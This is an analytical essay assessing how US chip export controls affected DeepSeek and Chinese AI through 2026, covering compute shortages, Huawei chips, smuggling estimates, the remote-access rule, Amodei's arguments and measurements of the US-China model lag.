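The surge that Heim and Huang had in mind came almost at once. R1's popularity led to widespread outages, and DeepSeek stopped accepting new users for a time. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks DeepSeek far more likely lacked the compute to serve so many people. American companies had similar trouble in the same period. Altman said that OpenAI had to limit use of its GPT-4.5 model because it had run out of chips. So an overloaded service doesn't by itself show that export controls are working.

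Citing people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed R2, the planned successor to R1, after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek then returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. According to the same report, after R1 came out, Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. If so, China's own policy partly caused the delay.

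DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April 2026, and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned its capacity to serve V4 would be limited until the new Ascend 950 systems shipped in large numbers later in the year. Before V4's release, The Information had reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of the same chips, and that the price had risen 20% in a few weeks.

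Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, according to AI Proem's *Part 2*. That may not have included pretraining, which needs the most computation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, found no evidence that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for that stage, and thought it still reserved Nvidia chips for its most important training runs.

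Cunningham's estimates help explain why. A GB300, one of Nvidia's best chips, can do the work of about three to five Ascend chips when running a model, but eight to ten when training one. Running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and Huawei is fairly competitive on that measure. Training depends more on calculation speed. It also requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so one faulty machine can hold up all the others.

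Training on Chinese chips is possible, though. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham found the claim technically plausible and estimated that the run took about $10^{25}$ operations, over three times as many as V3's training run. LongCat performs well below the leading models.

In July 2026 a transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the meeting to May. Bloomberg reported on the leak in an article carried by Fortune (2026), but had not verified the transcript. Liang reportedly told the investors that his team knew how to train better models but was limited by compute. He also said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham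 thought this ratio reasonable for running models but too generous for training.

The transcript suggests that a lack of money, as well as the controls, limited DeepSeek. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford a training run on the scale under discussion even if it spent all of the $7 billion it had just raised on compute. In 2024 he had said that money was never the problem, but by 2026 DeepSeek was apparently short of both money and chips. The controls may have made the lack of money worse by forcing the company to buy less efficient hardware, but even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, DeepSeek would still have been much poorer than OpenAI or Google.

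In mid-November 2026 DeepSeek began limiting its free users. Some reached a daily limit after less than two hours, and others could no longer continue long conversations they had left for a week. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) also reports a cap of about 40,000 characters on a single message. In app notices, DeepSeek said the reason was a lack of compute. It had already had at least five partial outages or service faults since the start of October, one lasting five hours, according to 冀 (2026) in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*.

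Demand had grown fast. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November, more than any other model. Few companies could have expanded their data centres at that speed, with or without export controls. DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to restrict free users first, because it sold no subscriptions and earned nothing from their conversations. It left the terms for paying developers unchanged. The limits are good evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips, but they don't show how much of the shortage came from the controls.

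### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

When R1 came out, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had done very little with Huawei's chips. By the end of 2026, DeepSeek was writing much of the software that made those chips useful. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports that on 30 September DeepSeek announced programming tools for Ascend chips, which it had developed with Huawei. On 1 December it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950, and said the chips were already handling a large volume of user requests.

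DeepSeek's own figures show the system running impressively fast. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports a typical wait of 277 milliseconds before the first word of an answer, followed by about 138 tokens a second. The average request was long, at around 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97% of that text from earlier requests. The wait would be longer for entirely new text. The figures also cover only running a finished model, so they don't show that Huawei has solved the training problems reported in 2025.

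Huawei and DeepSeek's cooperation is the best evidence for the backfire argument. Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and companies stay with Nvidia partly because rewriting that software is costly. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) write that Huawei provides chips to DeepSeek, which "cannot buy the compute it needs", and DeepSeek provides the expertise to make them work. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. Because DeepSeek has published its code, other companies can make the same switch at lower cost.

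Shan and Patel also mention pressure within China to build a fully domestic industry, so the controls were not the only cause. Huawei can't yet supply everything Chinese companies want. Its main constraint is how many chips it can produce, according to Yicai Global's report on the leaked transcript.

### What each side had predicted

The table compares these events with what people wrote in January and February 2025.

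| Event | Defenders of the controls | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Outages in early 2025 | Heim and Huang predicted trouble with surges in use | no prediction |
| Failure to train R2 on Huawei chips, 2025 | RAND called Huawei's chips uncompetitive | no prediction |
| V4, April 2026 | Ball expected that Chinese companies could still build strong models | expected more efficient Chinese models |
| Usage limits, November 2026 | Ball and Heim and Huang predicted difficulty serving many users | no prediction |
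| V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950, December 2026 | RAND expected Chinese chips to improve, but thought Huawei was falling further behind | predicted strong Chinese chips, without a date |

Defenders of the controls were more accurate about the chip shortages. They had said that DeepSeek would find it harder to serve users than to build a model, and DeepSeek's restrictions on its free users fit that prediction well. The shortages are evidence against the view that the controls had no effect, but they don't refute the argument that the controls backfired, because that argument assumes Chinese companies are short of chips. To refute it, one would have to show that the shortage slowed China more than the new ideas it prompted helped.

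Brookings did better on Huawei, but only partly. It predicted that China would make "leading-edge" chips, and the Ascend 950 is still well behind Nvidia's best. The prediction also had no date, so it could not have been proved wrong by December 2026. RAND's view that Huawei was falling further behind now looks too confident for running models, but holds up better for training them. V4 does not support one view over the other, since both expected Chinese companies to keep producing strong models.

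### Why nobody can observe a DeepSeek without controls

To settle whether the controls had failed, one would have to compare DeepSeek with how the same company would have done if it could buy any chip it wanted. DeepSeek was founded after the controls began, so it has no earlier record to use as a baseline. The controls also applied to every company in China at once, so there is no unrestricted Chinese company to compare it with.

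American companies are a poor substitute for a DeepSeek unaffected by the controls, because they differ from it in money, staff and customers, and the controls affected them too. CSIS points out that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand after 2022, so most of those it would have sold to China went to American buyers instead. The controls may therefore have helped the US even if they did not slow DeepSeek, and a simple comparison between the two countries cannot separate these effects.

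OpenAI had far more chips than DeepSeek, yet about eight months after V3 it trained gpt-oss with fewer chip hours than DeepSeek had used for V3, so a company doesn't need a shortage to become efficient. However, OpenAI could read DeepSeek's papers by then and may have learned from them. Liang, who knows which experiments his company had to give up, described the lack of chips as a serious handicap both before R1 and, if the transcript is genuine, more than a year after it. He could be wrong about what his engineers would have done with more chips, but his statements make it hard to believe that the controls left DeepSeek better off in those years. They don't settle whether China will gain in the long run from having its best AI engineers work on Huawei's chips.

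## The claim that the controls had to be tightened

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from R1. In his essay disputing DeepSeek's cost advantage, he wrote that the company's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He argued that DeepSeek had shown Chinese engineers could compete with American ones, so chips were the main thing the US could still withhold. His forecasts about compute have held up fairly well, but smuggling grew much larger than his essay led readers to expect, and the US government loosened the controls before it tightened them.

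### Amodei's unipolar and bipolar worlds

The argument has five steps:

1. Companies will keep spending more on training, however cheap any given level of ability becomes. AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Amodei thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
2. Several American companies will have that many chips by then. China's own chips will not be good or plentiful enough, so Chinese companies will need American ones.
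3. Only well-enforced export controls can stop them from getting millions.
4. If China gets the chips anyway, the world will be "bipolar", with extremely capable AI in both countries. Amodei doubted that this would stay balanced, because China could direct more of its talent and money towards military uses and has a large industrial base.
5. If China does not get them, the world will be "unipolar", at least for a while, and only the US and its allies will have such AI. Because AI can help to build better AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

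Amodei added that he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the medical and economic benefits of AI.

He had argued for stronger controls a few weeks before R1 came out, so his argument did not come from R1. R1 could have weakened it by showing that companies no longer needed many chips, but the growth in chip sales since R1's release suggests that they still do.

The first step is the hardest to assess, because Amodei didn't specify which chips he meant or whether one company had to own them all. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates of China's total, both about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but expresses confidence in the figure only to within a factor of ten. China as a whole may therefore already have "millions of chips",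 divided among many companies. xAI, a leading American developer, had only about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training runs also casts doubt on Amodei's figure of millions of chips. If most of the company's 2026 models needed fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each, a final training run takes only tens of thousands of chips. Amodei's figure is easier to defend as an estimate of what a developer needs for all its work, including research and serving millions of users.

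His essay also contains three forecasts that people can check before anyone knows whether the world will be unipolar:

- Chinese chips "won't be able to compete with US-made chips any time soon".
- The gap in compute between DeepSeek and the major American companies would "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres, because of the controls.
- Smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade in chips, but "it's hard to hide $100B or even $10B".

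### The H20 and the H200

Amodei and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wanted the US to ban the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. IFP warned that Chinese companies were about to receive more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. By RAND's ratio, those chips could do about as much computation as 194,000 H100s.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped sales to China. China had by then imported almost $18 billion worth, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

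The next dispute was about the H200, a much stronger Hopper chip. In January 2026, while the US was moving to allow its sale to China, Amodei told an interviewer that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports. The Institute for Progress objected in more measured terms, estimating that clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, had only a 1.5-fold advantage over H200s in training. A Chinese company with H200s could therefore match an American training cluster by paying about 50% more, and the Chinese government would probably cover part of the difference.

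Few H200s reached China at first. Chinese authorities held them at the border, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites Reuters reports that sales stalled repeatedly even after the US had approved them. On the black market, a server with eight H200s cost about $330,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. That was 50% above Nvidia's price for China, so Nvidia's price was roughly $27,500 per chip.

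For parts of 2025 and 2026, China's government was blocking chips that the US was willing to sell. This makes Amodei's forecasts harder to test, because American controls were not the only reason Chinese companies had too few chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could often rent chips they could not import, because the rules covered the sale and shipment of chips but not the remote use of a data centre abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented Blackwell chips from a Malaysia-based company, according to Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that updates Amodei's argument, cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Alibaba both trained their flagship models this way. Anthropic named smuggling and foreign data centres as the two routes to compute that the US most needed to close.

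By August 2026 a US agency was mapping these rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agency's interest followed the release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The government acted three months later, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. In November 2026, leaks revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive. According to Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note *Recursive Self-Denial*, reports followed that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted it. Huang resigned, but Nvidia reinstated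 him less than two weeks later.

Commerce released its rule on remote access in the middle of the scandal and filed it on 16 November. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, sets out the main changes:

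- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. This applies anywhere in the world, and also when an existing data centre takes on Chinese customers later.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence.
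- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.
- Most of the Biden administration's diffusion framework, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing in May 2025, is formally gone.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s in one data centre or several linked ones. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of the same speed to train V3. The same run would have taken about five months instead of two on 760 of them, so a Chinese company could still rent enough compute to repeat V3 without anyone needing a licence, but nothing close to a 2026 frontier cluster.

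The rule affected the market within days. Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of the B300, one of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, fell (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. But sellers put thousands of B300s up for resale (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*), and one vendor in Shenzhen said he had Russian and Iranian customers too. Some chips that Chinese companies used to rent legally may therefore end up on the black market.

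John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). At least two gaps remain, however. One is that Chinese companies may legally build data centres inside the US and use them from China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

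The other gap comes from open weights. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that at least 16 companies outside China, including Amazon, serve DeepSeek's latest model. American providers run it on American chips. Ball had argued that the controls would stop China from serving AI to huge numbers of people, but DeepSeek can reach foreign users without owning the chips that run its model.

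### The gap in compute

When R1 came out, the major American companies probably had four to six times as much compute as DeepSeek. Estimates from 2026 are larger, though they compare different things. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Institute for Progress, 2026) gives the top American labs a lead of about 10 to 1. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the national advantage at 9 to 1 and uses it to argue that the US has room to slow down. Rhodium Group compares all the AI compute installed in the US with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad.

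| Estimate | What it compares | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | leading AI companies | 10× |
| Parrack | national AI compute, October 2026 | 9× |
| Rhodium Group | US compute and compute available to Chinese firms, before stricter enforcement | 6× |
| Rhodium Group | the same in 2027, with strict enforcement | 12× |
| Institute for Progress | compute obtained in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 31× |
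| Institute for Progress | the same, if the US allows sales of the B30A | under 4× |

The B30A is a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China. The last two rows show how much depends on American policy, but they cover only one year's new chips, so their figures change much faster than the total stock does.

The middle of this range is easy to check. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 75% of the world's AI compute is in the US, according to the Institute for Progress, which makes 16.5 million. China had about 1.2 million that it had made or imported legally, plus an estimated 660,000 that smugglers had brought in:

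$$\frac{16.5}{1.2 + 0.66} \approx 9$$

Without the smuggled chips, the ratio would have been about 14. By this rough calculation, poor enforcement reduced the US lead by about a third.

The gap between the largest American and Chinese data centres has also widened. In January 2025 Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's entire stock of chips was a third to a half the size of xAI's Colossus cluster. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the successor to that cluster. This comparison exaggerates the national gap, because Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips elsewhere, but it fits Amodei's forecast.

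So the gap probably did grow, but it is harder to establish whether it grew "because of export controls", as Amodei predicted. American companies also had far more money to spend, and China turned away some of the chips it could have bought. The forecast also does little to settle the dispute between hawks and cooperation advocates, because someone can accept every number in the table and still doubt that a unipolar world would be safe.

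### Huawei's production

Huang has claimed that China is "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman reply in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese chips are improving on many measures, but that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. A competitor to Nvidia would need to make good chips in large numbers, and Huawei is behind in both quality and quantity.

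David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, launched in 2026, still trails Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

The difference in quantity is even larger. Feith cites an estimate that the US will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as much. Anthropic cites another analysis, which projects that Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

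The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies can't yet make much of it. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computation out of each gigabyte, for a total advantage of roughly 200 to 1. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory should shrink to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but its chips should do nine times as much with each gigabyte, for a total of about 100 to 1. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach 11%.

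These estimates differ on whether Huawei is slowly gaining or losing ground, perhaps because they make different assumptions about foreign memory. All of them put its 2026 output below 5% of Nvidia's, so Amodei's first forecast has been right for nearly two years. But "any time soon" gives no date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong until someone decides that "soon" has passed. The forecast also fits training models better than running them.

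### How much smugglers moved

The evidence most severely tests Amodei's forecast about smuggling. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways. First, its researchers added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legitimate suppliers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the volume each one handled. The methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively, and the combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

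The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling gets noticed. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

SemiAnalysis has a larger figure, which runs into 2026. Nanos and colleagues write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. They do not convert the power into a number of chips, but a rough conversion is possible. Suppose that each Blackwell chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling:

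$$\frac{1{,}500{,}000 \text{ kW}}{2 \text{ kW per chip}} = 750{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

Epoch AI's data on the missing Megaspeed chips, most of them Blackwells, imply a price of about $34,000 each. Earlier cases involving H100s imply about $25,000 each. H100s also use less power, so the same 1.5 gigawatts would power more of them.

| If the chips were | Power per chip (assumed) | Number of chips | Price per chip | Total value |
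|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly Blackwells | 2 kW | 750,000 | $34,000 | $26 billion |
| all H100s | 1.4 kW | 1,070,000 | $25,000 | $27 billion |

The value is about the same either way, more than 2.5 times the $10 billion that Amodei thought would be hard to hide. These are manufacturers' prices, and Chinese buyers may have paid 1.5 to 2 times as much. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips, without cooling and other equipment, the number of chips and their value would be higher. At the Blackwell price, the roughly 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's lower estimate for the end of 2025 would be worth around $16 billion.

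Amodei can still claim to have been literally right, because the smugglers did not hide the trade very well. Nanos and colleagues found signs of it in public statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some of these are ordinary servers, but those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests they contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the visible trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more.

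But Amodei used the forecast to argue that smuggling could not give China the chips it needed, and that conclusion looks much weaker. The smuggling was visible and continued anyway. US prosecutors have charged people connected with Supermicro, an American server company, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, yet smuggled chips still made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Amodei did insist that the controls had to be well enforced, so defenders of his argument can blame the enforcement, but they then have to explain why future enforcement would be better.

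### The case against tightening

One objection to tighter controls is that each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), an article from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and notes that some Chinese developers had started to train on domestic chips. A second objection is that the US can threaten to cut Chinese companies off as long as they depend on Nvidia, but it can make that threat only once. According to Rhodium Group, Huang and other opponents of tighter controls combine the two objections.

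Anthropic replies that China began its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the controls. The Institute for Progress similarly argues that selling H200s would add to China's compute without doing much to slow its chipmakers. China's handling of the H20 and H200 supports both arguments, because it restricted American chips when it could import them and so is evidently determined to become independent. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that many Chinese commentators feared the leverage that opponents of tightening hope to keep. An opponent could answer that the earlier controls created this fear, and I don't see how to rule that out.

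Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 illustrate how much the controls could affect the American advantage in compute. In one, the US lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the advantage in each scenario.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
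|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 17× | 5× |

Strict enforcement gives the US a larger lead in both columns, but the comparison assumes that American policy does not affect which column China ends up in. If rentals would keep Chinese production slow and strict enforcement would speed it up, the US lead in 2030 would be 5× under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the US a larger lead in the meantime, 12× rather than 7× in 2027. That matters a great deal to someone who expects 2026 and 2027 to be decisive, as Amodei did, and much less to someone who expects AI to develop gradually.

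Strict controls alone probably could not produce the fast growth in the right-hand column, because Huawei already has strong reasons to expand and cannot get the memory it needs. On present evidence, I think tightening the controls enlarges the American lead for at least a few years, but the evidence for a benefit beyond 2030 is much weaker.

A larger lead in chips might still not achieve what Amodei wanted. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares AI to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough weapons to deter its rival but doesn't need as many as its rival has. China has enough chips for a training run that uses 100,000 of them, and possibly for runs several times larger, even if the US has far more in total. If runs of that size are enough for very powerful AI, the world will be bipolar with a US lead of 9 to 1 in chips, and perhaps even with a lead of 17 to 1. CSIS adds that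 if current trends continue, a single run may need millions of chips by 2030, and the size of the US lead would then matter again.

### Who profits from each position

Nvidia has the most obvious interest in looser rules, since it sold so many H20s in a short time. That interest is weaker than it looks while chips are scarce. The Institute for Progress argues that making H200s for China uses factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American customers, so Nvidia could sell most of its output without China. Nvidia is probably more worried that Huawei could, in the long term, take the Chinese market permanently and then compete abroad.

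American AI companies gain from tighter controls because their Chinese rivals get fewer chips and they can buy more themselves. This includes Anthropic, although Amodei's argument that the US must stay ahead does not depend on his company's sales. Large American cloud companies would benefit from Rhodium Group's rental scenario because Chinese customers would have to rent from them.

Within China, tighter American rules help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor, while Alibaba and ByteDance lose access to better chips. The data centre operators in Southeast Asia that had built for Chinese tenants are among those most clearly hurt by the November rule. Many are now trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended loans for some of their projects.

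## The claim that China was catching up

Many people took R1 as evidence that the American lead in compute no longer produced better models, and they expected China's best models to match or surpass America's. That had not happened by December 2026, when the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind on one widely used index. Other estimates from 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, and they differ on whether the lag has shrunk since R1.

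### What people expected in January 2025

Two days after Amodei published his essay, the Hugging Face post *Anthropic CEO* argued that open Chinese models had caught up with closed American ones and, given their momentum, "might be taking the lead soon".

Amodei had written that DeepSeek's model was close to "US models 7-10 months older". He was describing V3, not R1, and he counted from when Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 was released only about six months after Sonnet. Another objection in the Hugging Face post was that the Sonnet he called better at coding was an updated version from October 2024. If so, he combined the older version's date with the newer version's ability, which makes DeepSeek look further behind.

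Amodei accepted that R1 had roughly matched o1, but he thought this was a passing effect of a new training method. Companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning, so spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. At this "crossover point", any company with a strong pretrained model could make a good reasoning model cheaply. He expected the leaders to soon spend hundreds of millions of dollars on this stage, and then billions. Several companies could make good reasoning models for the moment, but he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true".

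### How to measure a lag

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first had the ability that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. If $F(t)$ is the best American score at time $t$ and $C(t)$ is the best Chinese score, then

$$\text{backward-looking lag} = t - \min\{s : F(s) \ge C(t)\}$$

$$\text{forward-looking lag} = \min\{u : C(u) \ge F(t)\} - t$$

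The forward-looking lag requires a forecast, so people who quote a lag usually mean the backward-looking one. Below, "lag" also means the backward-looking lag unless otherwise stated.

Companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) describes three ways to estimate the lag despite this. An analyst can count from the last American frontier model that scored lower, which overstates the lag, or from the first that scored higher, which understates it. The analyst can also fit smooth trend lines to both countries' scores and measure the distance between them.

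Epoch AI gives R1 a score of 139.3 on its index of general capability. That is between the scores of two OpenAI models: o1-mini, released in September 2024, at 136.6, and the full o1, released that December, at 142.7. R1 was therefore between one and four months behind OpenAI.

Analysts also need a way to put models that have taken different tests on one scale. Many use item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions they answer correctly, and each question's difficulty from the ability of the test-takers who answer it correctly. A computer adjusts both sets of estimates together until they predict the actual results as well as possible.

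CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a simple version of this method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of V4. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are then $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio between their odds is the same for every task. CAISI scaled its scores so that 200 extra points triple the odds. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260. The ratio of their odds is

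$$3^{(1260 - 800)/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$$

V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task were thus about one-twelfth as high. The difference in success rate can be large or small, depending on how hard the task is.

| Chance that GPT-5.5 solves the task | Chance that V4 Pro solves it |
|---|---|
| 99% | 89% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 1% |

The two models would therefore have similar scores on a benchmark of mostly easy tasks but very different scores on a harder one.

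The factor of 12 is an average, because the method gives each model a single ability score for all subjects. V4 Pro was much closer to GPT-5.5 in mathematics, where it scored 96% or 97% on three competitions and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. It was much further behind on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, where it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

### Measurements from 2023 to spring 2026

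On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, Chinese models trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and American companies made every model that led the index in that period. The index uses item response theory to combine benchmark scores, and it estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how sharply scores on it rise with ability.

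R1 was close to the low end of that range. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release. So R1 came at an unusually good moment for China, and anyone who expected the gap to keep shrinking at the same speed was extrapolating from that moment.

CAISI's evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 from August 2025. CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and weighted each field equally. It also fitted a longer trend using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, in which the American lead stayed at roughly eight months. CAISI's estimate and Epoch AI's average both fall within Amodei's range of 7 to 10 months.

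Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% on a user-preference leaderboard in March 2026. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% and called it the lowest on record. The main problem with these percentages is that preference leaderboards usually work like chess ratings, in which the zero point is arbitrary and a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning. If the top model were rated about 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and users would prefer its answers about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing either model.

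### Kimi K3 and its successor

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and Moonshot promised to release its weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of building web pages. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in a report titled "China has caught up in ..." that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. The analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, were more cautious and thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks".

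scaling01 measured K3's lag on two indexes and got very different answers. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, placed K3 between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. That is a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimated a preliminary score of 155.5, between two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The trend lines for the two countries gave longer lags of 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 on Epoch AI's.

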